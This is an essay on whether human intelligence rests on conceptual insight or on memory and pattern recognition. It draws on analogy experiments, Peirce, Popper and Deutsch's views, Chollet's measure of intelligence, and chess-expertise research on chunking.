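# Does human intelligence rest on conceptual insight or on memory and pattern recognition?

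## What is the disagreement about?

Human intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems, and psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it rests on. Supporters of the insight view think it is chiefly the ability to form new concepts, and they cite the great scientific discoveries as proof. Others hold the memory view, that intelligence is chiefly stored knowledge and the ability to recognize patterns in it, and that scientists make their discoveries this way too. They also disagree about how to make a mind more intelligent, including how much a bigger memory would help.

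### One problem solved in two ways

In a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker, a doctor must treat a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in front of it, while a weak ray would harm neither. A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up to a destructive dose only where they meet.

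One way to reach this solution is to remember something similar. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from all sides, but mines under them will go off if a large force passes. The general splits the army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads. Among students who read this story and were told that it might contain a hint, 76 per cent proposed converging rays.

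The other way is to see the problem differently. The puzzle mentions no second path to the tumour, so the solver has to switch from thinking of one ray on one line to thinking of a dose that can arrive in parts. Four of the 50 students who were given no story found the split-dose solution. Their answers alone don't show whether they rethought the problem or remembered something of their own, such as a magnifying glass in the sun.

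Conceptual insight is forming a concept or a way of representing a problem that is new to the thinker and makes a solution possible. Psychologists call this change restructuring, which *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry* (Ohlsson, 1990) defines as a change in representation. It often follows an impasse and arrives with a sudden "aha!", the pattern that *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* uses to define insight in problem solving. Pattern recognition is classifying or completing something new by its likeness to cases stored in long-term memory, the lasting store of facts, events and skills. Working memory holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once, but a familiar group of elements, called a chunk, counts as only one item. For example, "small forces converging from all sides" is one item for somebody who knows the fortress story well, but several for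 somebody who doesn't.

People can have the right case in memory and still fail to use it. In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students memorise the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then gave them the tumour problem. Of the 12 students given a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the story equally well.

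Gick and Holyoak's results fit both views. A defender of the insight view will say that noticing the connection between the story and the medical problem is the insight, since it takes an abstract idea that covers both armies and rays. A defender of the memory view will say that people who miss the connection have failed to retrieve the story. Gick and Holyoak suggest that a recall task may lead people to store a story in too much detail for it to match a medical problem.

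Whether a concept counts as new also depends on who is solving the problem. If two diagonally opposite corner squares are cut off a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. *Mutilated chessboard problem*, an encyclopedia article, gives the short proof. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1999) used this example as a model of creativity. He called a solution creative if it involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it.

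For a chess player, though, the colours of the squares are everyday knowledge. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess players solved this puzzle more often than other people and felt less of an "aha!" when they did. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that they were also surer of the answer. On a puzzle about eight coins, where chess knowledge didn't help, the two groups had similar difficulty and reported the same degree of insight. So the same proof can be a discovery for one person and close to recall for another, which is why the definition of conceptual insight has to mention what the thinker already knew.

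### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians have their own way of classifying inferences. In his 1878 paper *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described every inference in terms of a rule, a case and a result, using a bag of beans as his example.

- Deduction applies a rule. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
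- Induction infers a general rule from repeated cases. These beans are from this bag, and they are all white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction proposes a hypothesis because it would explain a surprising fact. There is a handful of white beans on the table, and all the beans in this bag are white, so the handful probably came from this bag.

In 1878 Peirce called the last of these "hypothesis". By the time of a 1903 lecture, *MS 475-476*, he was calling it abduction.

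Some abduction needs only pattern recognition, so we can't simply assign induction to the memory view and abduction to the insight view. Someone who guesses where the beans came from matches a handful to a bag they already know about, which takes no new concept. Other abductions go much further. Boyle's law states that a gas under twice the pressure shrinks to half its volume. To explain this, physicists supposed that a gas consists of tiny particles, which nobody had seen, flying about and striking the walls of the container. For Peirce, the great difference between abduction and induction was that a hypothesis can introduce a different kind of thing from anything observed. The memory and insight views disagree about where such hypotheses come from.

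Peirce also thought that any two things resemble each other as strongly as any other two, if far-fetched resemblances count. If so, people can't find the useful memory by likeness alone. A tumour resembles both a fortress and a potato, so something has to determine which features matter before the matching starts. Defenders of the memory view can reply that people learn from experience which features were useful. That reply is convincing for a doctor reading a thousandth X-ray, but less so for the first person to think of a gas as a crowd of particles.

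### Three questions that people run together

In much of the argument, people are answering different questions. People who cite Kepler's orbits or Einstein's relativity are asking what produces great discoveries. People who cite test scores are asking what everyday intelligence consists of and why some people have more of it than others. (Many such tests measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.) People who want to build a better mind, or improve an existing one, are asking what would make a mind more intelligent.

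Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. For example, the ability to form concepts could be essential to discovery but not help explain why one person outscores another, because nearly everybody has it. Similarly, sprinters need legs to run, but legs explain almost none of the differences between their times because nearly every sprinter has two.

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, holds a view of this kind. He argues that a human brain can run any program, given enough time and memory, so people can in principle understand anything another mind can. Brain damage aside, he attributes differences between people to their "software", which includes the ideas and interests picked up from their culture. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, objected that more than a fifth of American adults can't total a bank deposit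 slip, and that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs. Deutsch replied that parents may treat children differently in ways that no researcher has thought to measure.

Patel seems to have the stronger argument here, since Deutsch didn't suggest what the unmeasured cause might be. But they were arguing about differences between people. Even if Deutsch is wrong about every twin study, he could still be right that the theory of quantum computing required a new concept that no amount of recall would have supplied.

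### Strong and weak forms

Each view comes in a strong form, which allows no exceptions, and a weak form, which is about what usually happens.

| Position | Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong insight view | No amount of memory and matching yields a new concept. | Minds or machines with vast stores keep failing at problems that need a concept outside the store. | One new concept that came from storage and matching alone. |
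| Weak insight view | Memory and matching rarely yield a new concept. | Most major discoveries turn on an idea with no close precedent. | Most discoverers knew a close precedent and used it. |
| Weak memory view | Recognition does most of the work. | Insight problems become easy for people who have the right knowledge. | People who have the right knowledge often fail to use it. |
| Strong memory view | Insight is nothing but recognition. | Every apparent insight traces back to a stored case. | One discovery that no case known to the discoverer could have suggested. |

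A single clear counterexample would refute the strong form of either view. The weak forms are claims about how often people rely on insight or memory, so a story about one genius can't decide between them. Chess players' performance on the mutilated checkerboard problem is evidence for the weak memory view. The students who memorised the fortress story and then failed to use it are evidence against it.

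Deutsch comes close to the strong insight view because he treats creativity as different in kind from even very clever behaviour. He told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest relies on a sophisticated inherited program and uses no creativity. People telling stories about wolves round a campfire do need creativity, he said, though the task takes far less programming.

The usual slogan for the strong memory view comes from Herbert Simon, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, whom Medical Xpress (2013) quotes as calling intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". But intuition here means an expert's quick judgement, which is very different from inventing a concept. Simon's theory was also broader than the slogan. Reviewing what psychologists knew in 1991, he attributed problem solving to two processes, the recognition of familiar cues and selective heuristic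 search, which means trying out promising steps using rules of thumb. In a passage that the blog Farnam Street reproduces, he expressed the weak view, describing the recognition of cues as "a major component of expertise".

Recombination, making a new idea by joining existing ones, falls between the extremes, and each camp wants to count it as support for its own view. The AI researcher François Chollet says people use "reasoning" to mean either fetching a stored procedure from memory and filling in new values, or assembling a new procedure on the spot from pieces of old ones. Only the second is intelligence in his sense, although he thinks people always mix the two: "We have a memory, but we are not a memory." In *Francois Chollet*, a 2024 conversation, his interviewer, Patel, asked why creativity couldn't simply be interpolation, or filling in the space between known examples. Patel said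 that scientists' biographies show them playing with existing ideas and setting them side by side. Chollet granted that interpolation can be creative, but denied that it can handle every kind of novelty.

Since Chollet's new procedures also consist of old pieces, defenders of the insight view can't reasonably require insight to create concepts from nothing. They need to show that combining old pieces sometimes involves more than recognition. This is hard to test because either side can reinterpret results that count against it. Someone who favors memory can find some precedent for any discovery after the fact, while someone who favors insight can dismiss any success as mere memory. Patel accused Chollet of doing the latter with AI systems: "When they do deal with novelty, then you just call it interpolation."

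The best protection is to choose the test before anyone knows the result. Chollet tried to do this with ARC, a set of small grid puzzles designed to be unlike anything a solver could have memorised. He conceded that enough practice on similar puzzles might still let a solver succeed by memorisation.

### Why the two sides disagree about a larger memory

If intelligence is mostly a matter of storing cases and matching new problems to them, then storing more cases should make a mind more intelligent fairly directly, since more problems will resemble one it has already met. Some people also ask whether such gains could contribute to an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in intelligence helps produce the next at an accelerating pace.

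Chollet accepted part of the premise, telling Patel that larger AI models learn from fewer examples because they have more reusable building blocks. But he used "skill" for what a model gains from added knowledge, and kept "intelligence" for the ability to master something unfamiliar with little data. Memory alone would be enough with a complete map of every situation that could arise, but nobody has one because the world keeps changing.

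Deutsch's reason is different. He thinks memory and speed are the only hardware limits on a mind and expects technology to extend both, but he doesn't think a lack of memory holds people back. He told Patel that people don't use all the memory they have. For example, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano during their conversation. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain's memory and speed so easily.

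The disagreement is partly due to the fact that "a larger memory" can mean two things. A larger long-term memory would hold more cases. A larger working memory would let a person keep more parts of a problem in mind at once, which might well help them find a new way of representing it. Someone who holds the insight view could expect a good deal from a larger working memory but little from a larger long-term memory.

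More stored cases can even make a problem harder to solve. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes a classic experiment in which people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method. They then tried a similar-looking puzzle that needed a different method. Many declared it insoluble, though people who had not done the first five solved it easily.

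The fortress experiments offer weak evidence of something similar. In Gick and Holyoak's study, 43 per cent of students who had memorised only the fortress story solved the tumour problem before any hint, compared with 20 per cent of those who had also memorised two irrelevant stories. The groups were small, the position of the fortress story also differed, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. But if the effect is real, adding memories without a better way of choosing among them made these students less likely to solve the problem.

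## Why do some hold that intelligence is the power to form new concepts?

Supporters of the insight view usually argue from science, where people have most clearly come up with ideas that nobody had before. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many different theories fit any given set of observations.
2. The successful theory often uses concepts that appear neither in the observations nor in earlier theories.
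3. Matching a problem to stored cases can produce only what memory already holds.
4. So discoverers must have some other power, the power to form new concepts.
5. This power is what makes human beings intelligent.

The philosopher Karl Popper worked out much of the logic behind this in the twentieth century, and Deutsch built a theory of the human mind on Popper's work.

### Many theories fit the same observations

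Popper rejected induction in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He argued that no number of observations can prove a general law, though a single one can refute it. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans have been seen. On Popper's account, scientists start with a conjecture, work out what they should observe if it is true, and then try to refute it. He didn't think they could start by simply observing, because they would first need to know what to observe. He once began a lecture by telling physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe.

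Deutsch (2011) uses the night sky to make the case in *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*. For millennia, most careful observers thought that the stars were lights on, or holes in, a hollow sphere turning around the Earth. Everything they saw fitted this explanation, but it also fitted a spinning Earth surrounded by distant suns. Deutsch thinks people could have stared at the stars for many lifetimes without discovering the second explanation.

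Deutsch's other example is the calendar. Before 2000, all of the thousands of calendars he had seen showed a year beginning with 19, yet he fully expected to see a 20 on 1 January 2000. He concludes that people rely on explanations, rather than repetition, to know which parts of their experience will continue.

The calendar example is weaker than it looks, because anyone who has watched a counter go from 199 to 200 remembers the leading digits changing and could predict the year 2000 from that. Deutsch could ask why people relied on the counter rather than on the thousands of times they had seen a year begin with 19. A defender of the memory view would answer that they had learned from experience that years count upwards. The stars are a better example, because nobody could remember seeing one up close.

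If many theories fit the evidence, scientists need a way to choose among them. Deutsch recommends explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would ruin them. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A story about another goddess with a different grievance would have explained winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, since it also explains why the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter. Deutsch's advice is good for choosing among guesses, but it doesn't explain how people come up with them.

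### Is a new concept more than old ones combined?

Deutsch writes that somebody had to think of white-hot spheres millions of kilometres across before anyone could interpret the dots in the sky that way. The observations certainly didn't contain that idea, but earlier ideas may have. People already knew about spheres and fire, knew that distant things look small, and could see the Sun every day. The idea that the stars are very distant suns looks a lot like a recombination of what they already knew.

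Deutsch doesn't deny this. In the same chapter he says people create theories by "rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas". So the claim that successful theories use wholly new concepts is stronger than he needs, and probably false.

A defender of the insight view can still argue that some discoveries alter existing concepts. Someone who imagines a winged horse joins two ideas without changing either. But mathematicians who accepted minus two as a number had to change what they meant by "number", because numbers had been used for counting, and nobody can own minus two sheep. A defender of the memory view can reply that even this change had a precedent, since the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta explained negative numbers as debts in the seventh century. But a debt is only a precedent for someone willing to treat an amount owed as a number in its own right. It seems fair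 to say that some discoveries change old concepts as well as joining them, which is enough for the weak insight view but leaves open whether that change takes a separate mental power.

### What matching can and can't produce

Pattern recognition can produce something that memory doesn't already hold, although simply looking something up cannot. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a "wug" and asked what two of them were. Most said "wugs", a word they had never heard. They could have formed it by analogy with "dogs" and "bugs", though forming a new plural is not the same as forming a new concept.

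Deutsch has a stronger version of the claim, about hypotheses. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, objects to the idea that people learn by Bayesian updating. This is a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The new probability of a hypothesis *h* after some evidence *e* is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true:

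P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Suppose an ancient astronomer considers two hypotheses, that the stars are lamps on a sphere and that they are holes in it, and gives each a probability of one half. If an observation is three times as likely with lamps as with holes, the probability of lamps rises to three quarters and that of holes falls to one quarter. But no observation can make it more probable that the stars are distant suns. That hypothesis isn't on the astronomer's list, so its probability starts at zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Deutsch concludes that updating probabilities can at best choose among existing guesses.

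In theory, there is a way around this. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal reasoner that starts with every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. Its hypotheses would include distant suns from the start, but no computer could ever work through them all. A list of every possible string of letters would likewise include next year's novels, but it wouldn't help anyone write one.

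Deutsch himself describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. The search has no fixed goal, he adds, because people's goals are also ideas, which they revise as they go. Both sides can therefore agree that people search, but they disagree about why people find good ideas as early as they do. Someone who holds the memory view will attribute this to experience with similar problems, and Deutsch's argument about updating doesn't rule that out.

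### Where do conjectures come from?

If discoverers don't get their ideas from observations, supporters of the insight view ought to explain where the ideas come from. Popper wrote that there is no logical method of having new ideas, and he left it to psychologists to explain how people get them. His logic would work just as well if every conjecture were a random variation on something the scientist remembered. In fact, he often compared the growth of knowledge to natural selection, in which the variations are blind.

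In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says that nobody can derive explanations mechanically from anything, and that people have to guess them. In his *Possible Minds* essay, he also says that all thinking is a form of computation. If so, some program in the brain must produce the guesses from what the brain already contains. The two claims are consistent if "derive" means reaching a conclusion by a rule that makes it likely to be true, because a program can produce guesses without making them likely to be true. But then his argument doesn't rule out a program that makes guesses by recombining memories and discards most of those guesses.

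In his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch says that nobody is close to knowing how brains create explanations. But he expects the answer to be fairly simple. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. "It is plausible that just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough," he writes of building a machine with the same ability.

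This argument is not very convincing. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a small genetic change could produce a bigger brain as easily as a new kind of program, so the genetic evidence fits a larger memory at least as well. Deutsch answered, in his interview with Patel, that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, despite having far less memory, if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron. Such an experiment would settle the matter, but nobody can do it, and Deutsch thinks it would be highly immoral to try.

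### Deutsch and Altman on quantum gravity

If the power to create explanations is what matters, we might recognise it in a machine by its discoveries. Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* describes how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put this to Deutsch, the author of *The Beginning of Infinity*, at an event in Berlin on 24 September 2025. Deutsch said that real intelligence means creating knowledge and not just repeating or remixing it.

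Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum physics with Einstein's account of gravity. The model could also tell the story of how it did this, including what problems it had been considering and why it chose that one. Altman asked whether this would show that the model had artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine's ability to think about anything a person can. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

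Altman had specified that GPT-8 would still look like a language model, so Deutsch was conceding that such a machine could turn out to be a thinker. But he was not offering a test that engineers could run on software. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as later saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

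The story is weak evidence on its own. A model trained on hundreds of scientists' memoirs could write a convincing story about a discovery it had made in some other way. Choosing motivations also differs from forming concepts. A chemist who invents a new concept to solve a problem assigned by an employer has still shown conceptual insight. So a model could fail Deutsch's test and still have the power to form new concepts.

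Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* raises a different objection, that a model might solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. Deutsch would presumably reply that anyone who can create explanations can do so in any subject. That is plausible for people, who learn physics with the same minds they use for everything else, but he would need another argument to show that it holds for machines.

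Nobody has yet had to apply the test. In November 2026 a physicist posted a paper on quantum gravity written with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls the paper unverified and contested. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim argues in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the paper doesn't come close to establishing a theory.

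### Most intelligent people never make a discovery

Even if great scientists have a special power to form concepts, it would be odd to define human intelligence by it, because most people never discover anything. A tax lawyer who has mastered thousands of pages of rules is obviously intelligent, but may never have had an idea that was new to the world.

Deutsch replies that everybody has used the power to form new concepts, because nobody could learn a language without it. A small child who hears "hot" near a stove could take it as the stove's name, an order to stay away or a description, and no adult can explain which is right until the child knows some words. So the child has to guess, and correct the guess when it fails. Deutsch thinks imitation also requires guessing. If somebody cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it, an onlooker can copy this usefully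 only by guessing what each step is for. On his account, children couldn't learn any complex culture unless they were full of creative ideas and criticism.

Deutsch also offers an explanation for why so few of those children went on to discover anything. For hundreds of thousands of years people had the ability to think, yet they made almost no progress. He infers that the ability evolved because it helped people preserve what their elders knew, and that early societies trained their members not to innovate. He lists a bigger memory among the changes that followed, since people who could understand complex skills had more worth remembering.

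But the long stagnation also fits the memory view. Early people had few ideas to recombine, so they would have made few discoveries even if nobody had held them back. Deutsch accepts that larger populations progress faster, but he denies that population size has ever been the biggest factor. His counterexample is ancient Athens, which was small compared with the rest of the world. But Athens had writing and a busy port, so Athenians could draw on the ideas of many people elsewhere.

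Animal behavior poses a problem for the argument from language. Patel described a cat that worked out how to open a door by climbing onto a worktop and jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. He thought this looked like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch attributed it, like the wolf's hunting, to an inherited program, which could work on a door handle as well as on a branch. But if an inherited program can explain the cat's behavior, a similar program might explain how children learn language. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, think children are born with much of their capacity for grammar.

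Deutsch's best answer is probably how children learn vocabulary. No gene could contain the meaning of "mortgage", so each child has to work it out afresh. This could count as conceptual insight, which by definition requires only that a concept be new to the thinker. But Deutsch hasn't shown that the child needs more than pattern recognition to do this. Language models now write fluently about mortgages, so either they have some of the creativity he describes or there is a way to learn a language without it.

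Popper would have drawn the line between humans and other animals elsewhere. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he held that both an amoeba and Einstein proceed by trial and error, but that Einstein deliberately looks for his own mistakes. On that view, criticism distinguishes human thinking more than conjecture does.

### Learning a lot from a little

Some cognitive scientists hold a version of the insight view that doesn't depend on great discoveries. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, contrast two accounts of learning. In one, a learner finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. In the other, a learner builds a model of what causes what and uses it to explain events, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. They think people do both, but that model building is central to human intelligence and that the neural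 networks of the time mostly lacked it.

They proposed two challenges to bring out the difference. In the Characters Challenge, a learner sees a single example of a handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet. People can usually recognise other examples of it, draw new ones, divide it into strokes and invent further characters in the same style. Neural networks were typically trained on thousands of examples of each digit just to recognise it. A program that Lake and others published in 2015 represents each character as a sequence of pen strokes, and it recognised new characters from one example about as well as people did.

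That program learned a set of strokes from other alphabets and formed the concept of each new character by recombining them, which suggests that the two sides differ less here than they seem to. The useful distinction is between remembering what a character looks like and having an idea of how somebody produced it.

The other challenge is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes before the temperature drops too far. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing network had about 924 hours of play but scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Lake and colleagues also point out that a person who knows the game can switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have to learn again from new rewards.

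By 2020 DeepMind's program Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, including Frostbite. But it needed even more practice than the 2015 network, so Lake and colleagues' point about how much people learn in two hours still holds. Memory may partly explain how people learn so much in that time, since adults new to Frostbite already know about ice, falling and cold.

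Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence rests on the same gap between practice and performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he pointed out that an engineer can buy as much skill as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his formula averages the following quantity over a range of tasks:

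generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the learner has practised. Chollet measures it by how much of the shortest program that solves the task is missing from the shortest program that best fits the training examples. For someone who has only seen the first two digits of years from 1900 to 1999, the shortest program is "always write 19". That program fails in 2000, so most of the solution is missing and the difficulty is high. The difficulty would be much lower for a learner who had also practised on years from other centuries. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a practical substitute.

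Chollet's definition avoids the objection about people who never discover anything, since everybody learns new skills. But it doesn't mention concepts. It supports the insight view only if people learn so efficiently because they form concepts, and a defender of the memory view could say that they do so because they have so much to compare a new task with. His formula also lowers a learner's score for prior knowledge. If two doctors learn a new procedure equally fast, and one of them has forty more years of relevant experience, the formula rates the experienced doctor as less intelligent. That is reasonable if intelligence means the ability to cope with something unfamiliar, but most patients would say that the experienced doctor's knowledge is a large part of her intelligence.

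## Why do others hold that intelligence is mainly memory and pattern recognition?

The best-known evidence for the memory view comes from chess. The game looks like a test of pure reasoning, since both players can see the whole board and luck plays no part. If strong players win mainly by remembering more, people may also do much of their other thinking that way.

Around 1940 the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but masters quickly thought of good moves while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) reports de Groot's view that the world champion Max Euwe understood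 a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot also showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner, showing each the board for five seconds. They used positions from real games and positions with the same pieces scattered at random.

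| Position | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | about 16 right | about 8 | about 4 |
| Real endgame (12–15 pieces) | about 8 right | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random | worse than the beginner on real positions | the same | the same |

The master seems to have recognised small groups of pieces that turn up in many games. The random boards suggest that he didn't simply have a better memory. He wasn't remembering whole games either. In a further test with nine new positions, he recognised four but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83 per cent of the pieces against 79).

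Three players make a tiny sample, but many researchers have since found the same effect of skill on real positions. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 51 students with six months to two years of training. Their recall of real positions predicted their playing strength better than any other test and explained 35 per cent of the differences in strength. Tests of planning and mental flexibility didn't predict it. However, the researchers estimated playing strength from ten puzzles rather than tournament results.

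### How chunking works

Chase and Simon explained the master's performance by chunking, which works roughly like this:

1. Over years of play, the master stores thousands of familiar groups of pieces in long-term memory.
2. On seeing a new position, the master recognises some of these groups.
3. Working memory holds a short label for each group instead of a list of its pieces.
4. To rebuild the board, the master uses each label to fetch the pieces from long-term memory.

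For example, a chess master can remember a castled king, the three pawns in front of it and the rook beside it as one chunk. Someone who can hold five such chunks can place 25 pieces. A random board has few of these groups, so the master has to remember pieces one at a time like everybody else.

To find out where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. They assumed a player took in one chunk per glance. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces from the same glance, so in the memory test Chase and Simon treated any longer pause as a boundary between chunks. Pieces a player put down in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour. Pieces separated by a long pause were related little more often than by chance. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were chains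 of pawns, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

The master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks in the middle-game positions, compared with 5.3 for the beginner. This didn't fit the assumption that everyone's working memory is the same size, which implies that the master should recall bigger chunks but no more of them. Fernand Gobet and Simon later proposed that common chunks grow into templates, which *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* describes as larger structures with slots for details that vary.

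The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words an educated adult can recognise. Gobet explains in *Chunks* that Simon and Kevin Gilmartin arrived at this number by computer simulation and extrapolation. Nobody has counted a master's chunks, and *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* (2024) puts the number at only about 10,000.

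Chess masters recall random boards slightly better than weaker players do, though textbooks often said that this advantage disappears completely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players recalled more than the weakest. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 600 times. A player rated 400 points higher, who would score about ten times as much as the weaker player in games between them, recalled about one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one.

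Chunking predicts that masters will remember even random positions better than weaker players, so this advantage need not mean they have better memories in general. Someone who knows tens of thousands of chunks will find a few in a random position by chance, much as a reader finds short words in a string of random letters. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage in other fields. The advantage is harder to explain if experts remember a position by grasping its overall meaning, because a random position has none.

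### Simon on intuition

Simon built a theory of expert judgement on these results. He said that intuition is nothing more than recognition, and in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) he described a mechanism for it. An expert's memory contains many rules, called productions, of the form "if you notice this, do that". When a doctor notices certain symptoms, one production brings a diagnosis to mind. The diagnosis then cues another production, which brings a treatment to mind.

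The doctor may be unable to say how she knew. Simon thought this was no more mysterious than recognising a friend, since most of us can't list the features we use to do that either. His account explains why experts have good intuitions only about their own subject and need years of practice to develop them. Simon and Chase estimated that it takes about 10,000 hours to become a chess expert.

In a 1995 lecture, *Explaining the Ineffable*, Simon similarly argued that the "aha!" of insight comes when something in the problem finally calls up knowledge the solver already had. This is less convincing than his account of intuition. Experts respond to familiar cues, but the students who had memorised the fortress story had the right knowledge and still didn't recognise the tumour problem as a cue for it. They had to see the problem differently before they could make the connection.

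### Masters also calculate

One objection is that chess masters spend hours in tournaments working out moves in advance. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in the 1980s that chess skill depends on this search, along with general knowledge and the ability to evaluate positions, and not on recognising patterns.

One way to test this is to give strong players less time. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* found that a top grandmaster, Garry Kasparov, played only slightly below his usual level against about half a dozen strong opponents at once. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to count blunders in games between the same grandmasters at different speeds. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 with less than thirty seconds. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that calculation matters a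 lot. Gobet replied that the players made only about 36 per cent more blunders despite losing more than five sixths of their thinking time.

Neither side had said beforehand how large an increase in blunders its theory predicted, so the results are weak evidence for either theory. A grandmaster can still do some calculation in thirty seconds, and counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games at that level.

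A newer study contradicts de Groot's finding that strong players look no further ahead than weaker ones. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues estimated how far ahead people planned in a simpler board game, and found that players planned further ahead as they improved. But according to SciTechDaily's summary, the players planned better because they recognised patterns faster and more accurately.

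Gobet argues that players use recognition repeatedly during a search. A player imagines a move, recognises something in the resulting position, imagines the reply it suggests, and repeats the process. In his computer model of a grandmaster, stored patterns generated 85 per cent of the moves considered and general rules of thumb generated 15 per cent. The model shows how recognition and search could work together, but it isn't a measurement of what people do.

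Chess programs give the memory view some further support. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that plays fast online games at grandmaster level without explicitly searching through possible moves. It learned from 15 billion move evaluations produced by Stockfish, a chess program that does search. With at most 270 million adjustable numbers, the network could hardly have stored all those evaluations separately, so it must have learned something more compact.

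A system that seems to choose moves by recognition alone may also be calculating ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network Leela Chess Zero. In positions where the network found a single best line, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

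### Why chess masters aren't good at everything

Chess skill doesn't transfer well to other tasks. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) cites evidence that masters' general memory is no better than average, even among those who can play many games at once without seeing the boards. In a 1927 study that Gobet and Simon describe, top masters did better than other people only on tests that used chess material. However, a 2016 review by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a modest correlation between chess skill and fluid intelligence.

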